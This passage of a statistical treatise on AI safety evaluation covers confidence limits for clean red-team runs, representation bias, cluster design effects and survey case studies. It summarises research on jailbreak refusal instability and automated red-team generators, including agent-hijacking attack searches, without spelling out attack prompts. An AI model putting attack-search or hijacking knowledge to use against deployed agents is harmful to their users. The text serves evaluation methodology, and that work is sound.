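In many of the most reassuring test results, the model never fails. If a model fails at rate *p* and the prompts are independent random draws from the target population, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for a medical readership in 1983. After no failures in 1,000 random prompts, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%.

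Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight widely used suites. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest that Kaur considered has 2,100. Zero failures on AdvBench would put the upper limit at 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass without a single failure, and calls such a pass a false certification:

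| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Small suites work well for fairly common failures. When the true failure rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false certification below 5%. Kaur uses such figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. At a failure rate of 0.001%, meeting the same standard takes 299,572 prompts.

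Kaur also uses a clean result to compare two hypotheses, that a model fails at rate *p* and that it fails half as often. Each prompt without a failure is slightly more likely under the lower rate, so a clean run raises the odds in its favour. With 520 prompts, the odds rise by a factor of about 14 if *p* is 1%, by 1.3 if *p* is 0.1%, and by 1.03 if *p* is 0.01%. By contrast, if *p* is 0.01%, one failure in the same suite nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate.

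Doubling the odds in favour of the better model takes about 1.4/*p* clean prompts. If 100,000 independent prompts is the most that anyone can run, a clean result cannot even double the odds for failure rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for such rare failures. Stricter standards raise this boundary. Someone who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, needs the odds to rise by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

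The limit of 100,000 prompts is a budget choice, and Perez and colleagues had already exceeded it in 2022, when they used automated methods to generate half a million questions. Ten times as many prompts would lower the boundary to a tenth. Comparing the suspect model with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, would only halve it. Kaur also notes that the boundary assumes a fixed list of prompts and that skilled attack campaigns can do better. A weaker part of the calculation is its assumption that the model fails as often in use as it does in the suite, which more prompts would not fix.

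Kaur acknowledges that without an assumption linking the test prompts to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate after release. If that rate is *p*, failures occur at a rate of *kp* in a suite with representation ratio *k*. After *n* clean prompts, the rule of three limits *kp* to 3/*n*, so the limit on *p* is 3/(*kn*). For 100,000 clean prompts, that limit is 0.003% if *k* is 1, 0.03% if *k* is 0.1, and 0.3% if *k* is 0.01, but there is no limit if *k* could be 0.

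Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and *k* is 0.01. On average, one in 100,000 of the suite's prompts then produces a failure, so a run of 100,000 prompts has a 37% chance of finding none. A random sample of the same size would contain about 100 failures. Testers who applied the rule of three to a suite run with no failures would report a failure rate below 0.003%, although the true rate is more than thirty times as high.

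A *k* of 0.01 is a severe mismatch. It could arise if the model failed only in very long conversations and the generator produced them a hundredth as often as users do. A milder mismatch would show up in the results. With a *k* of 0.5 and a true rate of 0.1%, the suite would produce 50 failures on average, so a clean run would be almost impossible. A large clean suite therefore rules out a high failure rate combined with a moderate bias, but not a high failure rate in situations that the generator hardly ever writes. Developers are also least likely to have found and fixed the problem in those situations.

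### The choice of population and the worst case

Every figure in this section depends on the target population, which somebody has to choose. Suppose a suite is a fair sample of harmful requests and the model fails on 0.5% of them. For the population of harmful requests, *k* is 1 and there is no ceiling. Suppose also that such requests make up 1% of all conversations and the model never fails in the rest. Across all conversations, the failure rate is then 0.005%, *k* is 100, and the same suite is worth about two random conversations. Both answers are correct because they concern different failure rates. "All possible inputs" is an unsuitable target population because a failure rate over every string anyone could type would mostly describe gibberish.

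People must also decide what counts as one unit. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of AI agents on dangerous tasks with several steps, such as setting up their own infrastructure. Evaluators start the agent at each step and record whether it completes that step. Suppose the agent fails all ten tries at each of four steps, and the evaluators want 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. Their results support that claim for a campaign of up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

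Both claims assume that the agent's chance of passing a step in real use is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The test can't show whether this is true, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption plays the same role as assuming that *k* is at least 1, and it has to hold at every point, not just on average. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns some shared circumstance makes every attempt succeed, and that in the others every attempt fails. Tests from a fresh start will show a 1% success rate at each step. Multiplying these rates would put the chance of passing two steps in a row at 1 in 10,000, when the real chance is 1 in 100.

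For some risks, a developer may want to know the worst thing a model would do in any conversation. That is a question about a maximum, so the failure rate is the wrong quantity to measure. Someone at a 2016 conference asked Meng how to define the data defect measure for a maximum or a minimum, and Meng's 2018 paper describes this as an open problem. If one conversation in ten million ends in disaster, a test suite that misses it understates the failure rate by only 0.00001 percentage points but is completely wrong about the worst case.

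A random sample is little help here either. If testers draw 100,000 conversations at random from those ten million, the chance that the sample includes the disastrous one is 1%. The number of random prompts a suite is worth is therefore a poor measure of its ability to find rare disasters. Testers who care about the worst case have to search for it, and a hostile suite with a *k* of 50 may serve them far better than a fair sample, even though it is almost useless for estimating the everyday failure rate.

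## What happened when large surveys could be checked against the truth

Testers seldom learn a model's true failure rate, so they can rarely say how far off a test suite's estimate was. Survey researchers sometimes can, because officials publish the count after an election, and health agencies kept a running total of doses during the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns. With the true figure, researchers can solve the error formula for the data defect correlation. They have done this for two US presidential elections and for vaccination surveys in dozens of countries.

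### Two presidential elections

Meng's correlation of 0.005 comes from the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey that political scientists run with the polling company YouGov. Most respondents belong to panels that people join by choice, and YouGov tries to make up for this by inviting members who together resemble the adult population. The survey had 64,600 respondents, and public records later confirmed that 35,829 of them had voted. Meng compared the preferences of these confirmed voters with the official result in each state and in Washington, DC. He left out the usual survey weights because he wanted to measure the selection itself, not how well the weights corrected for it.

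The state correlations clustered around zero for Hillary Clinton, but almost all of them were negative for Donald Trump, centred near −0.005. The survey understated Trump's share everywhere except Washington. The usual 95% intervals contained Clinton's actual share in 26 of the 51 places, but contained Trump's in only three (Washington, Hawaii and Vermont), all with small electorates.

Meng then tested the law of large populations on these misses. Under the law, the error, measured in standard errors, should rise with the number of voters at a slope of 0.5 on logarithmic scales. Without selection bias, the slope should be near zero. The slope for Trump was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.09, and his actual share generally fell further outside the survey's interval in larger states. For Clinton the slope was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16, which is compatible with no bias. Her errors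 averaged zero, but the survey overstated her share in Republican states and understated it in Democratic ones.

The confirmed voters in the sample were about 0.026% of the 137 million people who voted. At that share, the formula gives a raw error of about 15 points and an effective sample size of about 10 for a correlation of −0.005. Meng's hypothetical poll of 2.3 million people is only 2.5 points off because it has the same correlation but covers a much larger share of the population. If that poll had underrepresented Trump's supporters as much as the real survey did, it would also have been 15 points off.

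Some of the 15 points may not be due to selection bias. Vote shares add up to 100%, so a sample with too few Trump supporters and about the right number of Clinton supporters must have too many people who are undecided or prefer someone else. Some of those people could be Trump voters who took part but did not say they supported him, and the formula would count that as selection bias.

Chooi tested this explanation on the 2024 edition of the survey, which had 60,000 respondents. For each adult drawn from a large census survey, YouGov had picked the most similar member of its panel. Before weighting, the typical error across states was 13 points for Trump, again an underestimate, and 5 for Kamala Harris. Of the 50,396 people asked which candidate they preferred, 2,999 said they were not sure. Even when Chooi counted all of them as Trump voters, Trump's share was too low in every state.

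The average correlation for Trump was −0.0044, and Chooi's effective sample sizes for the states range from 12 to 27. California's 4,035 respondents were as informative as 13 random ones, and Vermont's 85 were as informative as 12. These figures are less precise than they appear. They match the result of applying the average correlation to every state, so they differ only because the survey sampled some states more heavily than others. They also include respondents who did not vote.

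When Chooi kept only likely or confirmed voters, the correlation for Trump shrank to −0.0030, but the typical error was still 11 or 12 points. Keeping fewer respondents lowered the sampling fraction, which shrank the correlation, so the change from −0.005 in 2016 to −0.0030 in 2024 doesn't show that the survey became less biased. The growth of errors with state size was replicated less consistently than the bias. Trump's slope was again close to 0.5 among all respondents and likely voters, but not among confirmed voters.

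Published polls are much more accurate than these raw samples because pollsters weight their results. Harris led by 1.6 points in an average of 25 polls in 2024, but Trump won by 1.5. The average was off by about 1.5 points in each candidate's share, which is a typical error for a single random sample of about 1,000 people.

Chooi also corrected the raw 2024 figures using the correlation measured in 2016, which cut the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because Trump was running again and his supporters were missing from the surveys to a similar degree.

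### Vaccination surveys in the United States and India

The 2021 vaccination campaign allowed a direct comparison of large and small surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked three of these surveys against figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on adults who had received a first dose.

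Reinhart and Tibshirani's group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest of the three surveys with Facebook. It invited a random selection of Facebook's active users every day, and although only about 1% responded, that came to about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses per wave. The bureau invited a random selection of households by text message and email, so it could reach only the roughly 80% of addresses for which it had contact details, and 6% to 8% of those invited responded. The third survey was a poll of about 1,000 people by the news outlet Axios and the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and lends tablets to members without internet access at home. About half of those it invites respond.

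By mid-May, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and the Axios-Ipsos poll by 4.2. The usual formula gives the Facebook survey a margin of error of about ±0.2 points. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were far wider, and they contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

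The official count also has errors, mainly because some vaccinations are reported late. Bradley and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis assuming the count was wrong by up to 10%. With about 62% of adults vaccinated by then, a 10% error would be about 6 points, too little to explain the 17-point gap.

Weighting doesn't explain much of the gap either. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and it underrepresented people without a four-year degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 points. But Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos poll using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. This raised the poll's estimate by 1 point, to 2 points above the official figure, when the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. That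 suggests the Axios-Ipsos poll was more accurate mainly because of how Ipsos recruited people.

Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two of them also missed the official figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* gives another example from India. The Facebook survey there had about 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. A telephone survey of about 2,700 randomly selected people was closer, but its estimate was still 14 points too high, only about as accurate as one from a truly random sample of about 9 responses.

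The table compares these results with those from the elections. The US vaccination figures are medians for February to mid-May 2021 from the preprint of *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, so they differ slightly from those of Bradley and colleagues.

| Survey | Responses | Typical error (points) | Correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 election survey, Trump's share | 35,829 | about −15 | −0.005 | about 10 |
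| 2024 election survey, Trump's share | 60,000 | −13 | −0.0044 | 12 to 27 per state |
| Facebook survey, US | 250,000 a week | +13 | 0.0079 | 15 |
| Axios-Ipsos poll, US | 1,000 a wave | +1 | 0.0001 | 859 |
| Facebook survey, India | 25,000 a week | +37 | 0.0040 | 2 |
| Telephone survey, India | 2,700 a week | +14 | 0.0005 | 9 |

The Facebook survey's error was almost three times as large in India as in the United States, even though its correlation was smaller there. The Indian survey reached a much smaller fraction of a much larger population, so its quantity factor was 224, compared with about 33 for the US survey. The telephone survey's error was about the same size as the US Facebook survey's, although its correlation was only a sixteenth as large.

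### Using a biased survey to track change

Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that their survey overestimated vaccination. In their reply to an earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues, they object that the framework attributes every error to sampling and tests the survey on a task the survey was not designed for.

They illustrate the first objection with two invented surveys of a population that is half vaccinated. In one, the sample is random, but the interviewer is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The formula then gives a large correlation even though the selection was random. In the other, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and answer no. The estimate is 50%, which is correct, so the formula gives a correlation of zero even though selection depended entirely on vaccination status.

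The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had the vaccine, while Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that the Axios-Ipsos wording may have made it easier for unvaccinated people to be honest. Neither side had a trial that gave the two versions to similar groups of people, so it is unclear how much of the 17 points came from false answers. Bradley and colleagues concede that if some answers were false, the correlation measures total error and not selection alone. That makes it a weaker guide to what went wrong, but the effective sample size is just as small, because it depends on the size of the error and not on its cause.

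The second objection, that the survey's purpose is to track changes and local differences, is well supported over short periods. In the US data, the survey's estimate of the change from one week to the next was typically off by only 0.7 points. This was as accurate as using about 10,000 random responses in each week, whereas its estimate of the level was only as accurate as using 15. Its estimate of the gap between men and women was also better than its estimate of the level, equivalent to using about 2,000 random responses. A statistical search for sudden changes in the pace of vaccination found four periods in the survey data, all of which overlapped with those in the official data.

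The small weekly errors mostly had the same sign, so they added up over longer periods. Between early February and mid-May, the official rate rose from about 16% to 62%, while the survey's estimate rose from about 21% to 77%, overstating the rise by about 10 points. Applying the same method to the whole period instead of a single week gives an effective sample size of about 40. Bradley and colleagues also found that both large surveys overstated the pace of vaccination.

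Reinhart and Tibshirani's own two-group example predicts this. Its estimates are always 1.2 times the true rate, so they overstate every increase by 20%. The bias therefore grows with the true rate, even though people's willingness to respond never changes. Only relative changes, such as a doubling of the rate, are estimated correctly. Reinhart and Tibshirani also report that in each state the survey's estimates and the official figures rank the dates in much the same order. This is a weak test because the total number of vaccinated people can only go up, so any survey whose estimates also kept rising would pass it.

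In Germany, most early surveys underestimated vaccination rates and most later ones overestimated them. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared up to 50 academic surveys with official vaccination figures. Of the 34 that covered people aged 18 to 59, 29 missed the official figure by more than their confidence intervals allowed. Seven of the eight that began between February and June 2021 were too low, and 23 of the 26 that began later were too high. Subtracting an early estimate from a late one would usually have overstated the increase in vaccination by the sum of the two errors. Different teams ran these surveys, so part of the shift may come from differences in method, and the official figures aren't perfect either. Random selection did not prevent the overestimates, since every telephone or web-only survey in this age group that used it was too high.

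Researchers picked the better-known cases partly because something had gone wrong, so those cases can't show how often surveys fail. In the German study, von Glasenapp instead included every suitable survey with available data from a systematic collection, and most of them missed the true value.

Comparisons between US states gave mixed results. In late March 2021, the Facebook survey put about 65% of pairs of states in the same order by vaccination rate as the official figures did, when guessing would get 50%. By May the figure was 89%. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the task was hard in March because the states had similar rates, and that even a random sample of 20,000 people would have got only about 75% of pairs right. They calculate that, by summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match their survey's ranking. That is thousands of times the survey's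 effective sample size for estimating the national rate, but less than a tenth of its 250,000 weekly responses.

### From respondents to prompts

These cases matter for test suites mainly because they show the mechanism operating in real surveys as well as in algebra. Experienced organisations started from lists of real people, weighted most of their results and still reported intervals that missed the truth by many times their width. They could measure the error only because someone else had counted the votes or the doses. Testers who generate prompts before a release have no list of future conversations and usually no official count afterwards, so there is little reason to expect their selection to be more accurate.

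The values measured for surveys are much less useful for test suites. In mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was 77% when the true figure was 62%, a representation ratio of 1.24, which made the survey worth about 10 random responses. A suite with the same ratio, testing for a failure with a true rate of 0.1%, would measure 0.124% on average and be worth at most about 17,000 random prompts. The relative bias is the same in both cases, and the second number is larger only because random sampling measures rare failures poorly.

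The ratio of the estimated rate to the true rate does not carry over either. If 62% of people are vaccinated, the ratio can't exceed 1.6, because no survey can report more than 100%. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, it could be as high as 1,000. The likely reasons some people were missing from these surveys, such as education, politics and internet access, also have no obvious counterpart in how a model writes prompts.

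## How much of a large suite is repetition

Even without selection bias, a suite can provide far less evidence than its size suggests. The usual margin of error assumes that results on different items are independent, but testers usually build large suites by producing many items from each of a few ideas. For example, Anthropic's 1,086 Petri scores per model come from 181 seeds, each with two conversations and six scores in total. If the model lies in one of a seed's conversations, it is probably more likely to lie in the other.

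Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, who tend to think alike. They call such a group a cluster and use the intra-cluster correlation to measure how alike its outcomes are. For test items, the correlation is 0 if outcomes within a cluster are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters, and 1 if a cluster's items always pass or fail together.

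### The design effect

Suppose that a suite has *c* clusters of *m* items each, or *n* items in total, and that the model fails on a share *p* of them. Write *r* for the intra-cluster correlation, to keep it apart from the data defect correlation *ρ*. Each outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the number of failures in a cluster is the sum of these *m* variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different items. There are *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs, and each has a covariance of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Adding everything up gives

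variance of failures in one cluster = *m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

For independent items the expression in square brackets would be 1. It is called the design effect, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, trace it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If the clusters are independent of each other, the variance of the whole suite's failure rate grows by the same factor, so the suite is worth

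cluster-adjusted effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

This effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same random variation. Unlike the bias-adjusted effective sample size, it does not account for selection bias.

A suite with 200 seeds, 500 variants of each, and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 499 × 0.3, or 150.7, so its 100,000 prompts are equivalent to about 660 independent ones. Adding another 500 variants per seed would double the size of the suite but increase its effective size by fewer than two prompts. As the number of variants per seed grows, the effective size approaches a ceiling equal to the number of seeds divided by the correlation, which is about 667 here. The first few variants contribute most of the effective size. With only ten per seed, the suite would have 2,000 prompts, equivalent to about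 540 independent ones.

More seeds help much more than more variants. The table shows four ways to build a suite of 100,000 prompts with the same correlation.

| Seeds | Variants per seed | Design effect | Effective size | 95% margin at a 1% failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 150.7 | 664 | ±0.76 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 15.7 | 6,369 | ±0.24 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 45,455 | ±0.09 |
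| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | ±0.06 |

Variants are still worth having when seeds are expensive. If a new seed costs 100 times as much as running one variant, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from using about 15 variants per seed (√(100 × 0.7/0.3)).

When failures are rare, the correlation is close to 0.3 if the model fails on 30% of the variants of a few vulnerable seeds and never fails on the rest. With a failure rate of about 1%, the first suite in the table would then contain around seven vulnerable seeds, which would produce all of its roughly one thousand failures. Another 200 seeds might easily have included four vulnerable ones, or ten, and the wider margin reflects this uncertainty.

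### Clean results from related prompts

Repetition also makes it easier for a model to pass without a single failure. Suppose one seed in 300 is vulnerable and the model fails on 30% of its variants, for a true failure rate of 0.1%. A random set of 200 seeds has a 51% chance of containing no vulnerable ones, in which case the model passes all 100,000 prompts. If the 100,000 prompts were independent, the model would almost certainly fail at least one.

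Applying the rule of three to all 100,000 prompts would give an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the effective size of 664 gives 0.45%. Kaur regards this substitution as a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. With the same correlation of 0.3, this model gives a limit of about 0.11%. The limit is lower because, under this model, many seeds have small failure rates, which 500 variants of each seed would probably have revealed. If a vulnerable seed fails on every variant, only the number of seeds matters, and the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%.

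These limits differ so much because a clean run contains no information about the correlation. Testers have to estimate it from another suite or assume a value, and the cautious choice is to count seeds.

### Estimating the correlation

When there are failures, testers can estimate *r* from the suite's own results by comparing the variation between clusters with the variation inside them. Bay and Yearick give the standard formula:

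*r* ≈ (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1) × *W*)

*B* is *m* times the variance of the clusters' failure rates, and *W* is the average variance of the outcomes inside a cluster.

Suppose a suite has ten seeds with ten variants each, and the model fails on five variants of each of two seeds and on none of the others. Then *B* is 0.444, *W* is 0.056 and *r* is about 0.41, so the 100 prompts are worth about 21 independent ones. If each seed had produced one failure instead, the estimate of *r* would have been slightly negative, and Bay and Yearick advise treating negative estimates as zero. They also warn that the formula is unreliable when most clusters always pass or always fail, which is common in safety suites because most seeds never produce a failure.

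Testers can also calculate a cluster-robust standard error, which doesn't require *r*. For each cluster, they subtract the expected number of failures from the actual number and square the result. They then add up the squares, take the square root of the total and divide by the number of items. In the example, the expected number is one per seed, so the squares add up to 40 and the standard error is √40/100, or 6.3 percentage points, against 3 from the usual formula. This method works with clusters of different sizes but needs at least a few dozen of them, so the ten in the example would be too few in practice. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that makes such calculations for language model tests.

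A cluster-robust standard error is usually enough when failures occur in many clusters. If they occur in only a few, the standard error is poorly estimated and a beta-binomial model is better, provided testers check how much the result depends on the assumed distribution of failure rates across clusters.

Both methods require testers to know which items belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a way to find these groups when nobody has recorded them. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then uses those numbers to infer how many groups there are and which prompts belong to each. This will find paraphrases, but it can miss prompts that fail together without resembling each other.

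*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) examined whether different prompts produced similar results in four older benchmarks. The researchers recorded which of 8 to 14 models did well on each prompt, then compared this pattern with those they got by shuffling each model's results across the prompts. On all four benchmarks, at least some of their tests showed more similarity between prompts than chance would produce. Similar wording explained this on only one benchmark, which tested news summaries. On a benchmark of logical inference, the similarity was related to the reasons people had given for models' mistakes, such as an inability to add up numbers.

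Some of the similarity may just reflect difficulty, since many models will get a hard question wrong, so the study does not provide an intra-cluster correlation for any one model. It does show how much a score can depend on the mix of prompts. When Ailem and colleagues randomly weighted the prompts in 100,000 different ways, models' scores on three of the benchmarks varied by up to 10%. On the logical inference benchmark, the top two models changed places in about half of the cases.

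### Measured clusters

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought clustered standard errors to the attention of people who test language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated them for Anthropic models on three tests of ordinary ability. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in ten languages. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual standard error. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3.

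Templates can produce much stronger repetition. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a test of whether models can recommend the right maintenance for industrial equipment. Its questions come from formal rules, with about 45 questions per rule. For all 30 models tested, the correlation within a rule was around 0.9, so a model that got one question right usually got the others from that rule right too. Allowing for this widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, and the three best models were no longer distinguishable.

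| Test | Items | Clusters | Approximate *r* | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.5 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.1 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions | 0.3 | about 710 |
| DiagnosticIQ | about 5,000 | rules, about 45 questions each | 0.9 | 127 to 133 |

None of these is a safety suite, so the values can't be applied directly to one. The correlation ranges from mild to nearly complete, depending on how people wrote the questions. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much statistical information.

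Comparisons between models need a separate calculation. When two models answer the same prompts, much of the shared variation cancels, so the calculation depends on whether the differences between the models are similar within a cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines nine pairs of models on a benchmark with 14 categories. Four pairs were too close to separate when the questions were treated as independent, and six were after allowing for the categories. For one pair, the number of questions needed to separate the models rose from 432 to 13,621. Using the same prompts therefore doesn't remove the problem if one model is better at some categories and worse at others.

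### Several answers to one prompt

Language models choose their words partly at random, so testers often ask for several answers to each prompt. The answers to one prompt form a cluster, so the same formula applies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones.

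Repetition is most extreme when a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, put 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times at that setting. The answers hardly varied, so the repeats added almost no information. Counting all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard error too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30.

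How much repeated answers help depends on what the tester wants to estimate. Bay and Yearick analysed records of two Llama 3 models answering each of a set of mathematics problems 10,000 times. Answers to the same problem had an intra-cluster correlation of between 0.41 and 0.61, entirely because some problems were harder than others. For estimating the average score across all problems, 10,000 answers to one problem therefore gave about as much information as single answers to two different problems. But all 10,000 counted in full for estimating the success rate on that one problem, because the model had produced each answer independently.

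Miller considers a test in which the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts the variance by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. Lowering the temperature to make answers to the same question vary less is a mistake, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

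Safety tests do have a reason to repeat prompts, because models sometimes refuse a request on one run and help with it on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, producing 70,080 answers. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 answers. In a more detailed analysis of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the most common label for its prompt 92.5% of the time.

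Some of the instability came from the grading. When one model, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical answers to a prompt, the grader still labelled them inconsistently for 9 of 154 prompts. The grader also used three labels, which leave more room for disagreement than two. Counting partial help as a refusal, which left two labels, reduced the average share of unstable prompts from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Despite this instability, Larsen's 20 answers per prompt are still mostly repetition. If partial help counts as a failure instead, an average of 96.8% of a prompt's answers match its majority label. The variance within a prompt is then at most about 0.034, compared with about 0.14 across all the answers, so the intra-cluster correlation is at least 0.75. The 20 answers therefore give no more information about the failure rate on requests like these than 1.3 independent prompts would. They are more useful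 for finding out whether a model ever complies. At least one of the 20 answers gave full help in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, and a single answer would have missed many of these cases.

Grading the same answer repeatedly adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. A model that misjudges an answer once will probably misjudge it again.

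Published results don't always make clear which unit the testers counted. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which lists 4 of 328 prompts as producing a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The rate per answer is closer to what users would experience, but it can't be calculated from the card. Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers found none that reported how strongly outcomes were related to one another.

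Adaptive tests raise the same question about what counts as one trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the model's last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

### How many different things a benchmark measures

A suite can also be repetitive in the sense that all its items rank models in the same order. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured this for 22 benchmarks, using results from more than 8,400 model evaluations. They arranged the results in a table of tasks and models, then used a standard technique to split the differences between models into separate patterns. If the patterns account for shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on of the variation, the benchmark's effective dimensionality is

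1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

Two equal patterns give 2, while a 90% to 10% split gives about 1.2.

The Open LLM Leaderboard combined six benchmarks but had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. The figure was 7.9 for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, and 1.5 for a test of how well models use software functions, which has 20 categories. The highest figures, around 30, came from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks. However, in the version that Sha and Zhao examined more closely, only eight or nine patterns were stronger than chance would produce. They treat the measure as an upper limit because it roughly doubles the true number for pass-or-fail results.

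A suite of 500 tasks with an effective dimensionality of 7.9 can still be more informative than eight tasks, because many tasks that test the same skill can measure it very precisely. The figure also depends on which models are included, so adding a new kind of model could reveal differences that the old ones did not. For safety, a long list of categories is weak evidence of breadth. None of the 22 benchmarks is a safety suite, so these results don't show how far safety categories overlap.

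### Generators that narrow

Automated generators often become repetitive on their own, especially when their developers reward them for making the target model fail. In an early case, a generator that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 came to use the same word in most of its questions. Newer generators are more sophisticated but still tend to reuse whatever has worked.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) collects several examples from tests of whether attackers can hijack AI agents. In one system, two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples that guide its attacks. In another, a search that concentrated on known successes had a 45.5% success rate and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while a search that explored had a 40% success rate and found 81. A team that looked only at the success rate would have chosen the search that found fewer weaknesses.

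OpenAI had similar trouble in early experiments with a model it trained to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single target. Training it against many targets with different strengths encouraged variety, because no one strategy worked on all of them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate, since other kinds of model training also reduce variety.

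The design effect shows how much information such narrowing loses. Suppose two strategies each supply 40% of a suite's prompts and five others supply 4% each. For estimating the average failure rate across all the strategies an attacker might use, these seven unequal clusters give about as much information as three equal ones. If the correlation between results within a strategy is 0.1, the suite can give no more information than about 30 independent prompts, however many the generator writes. This calculation assumes that the seven strategies are a random selection from all possible ones, which is unlikely if the generator keeps only those that succeed.

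### Repetition and selection bias

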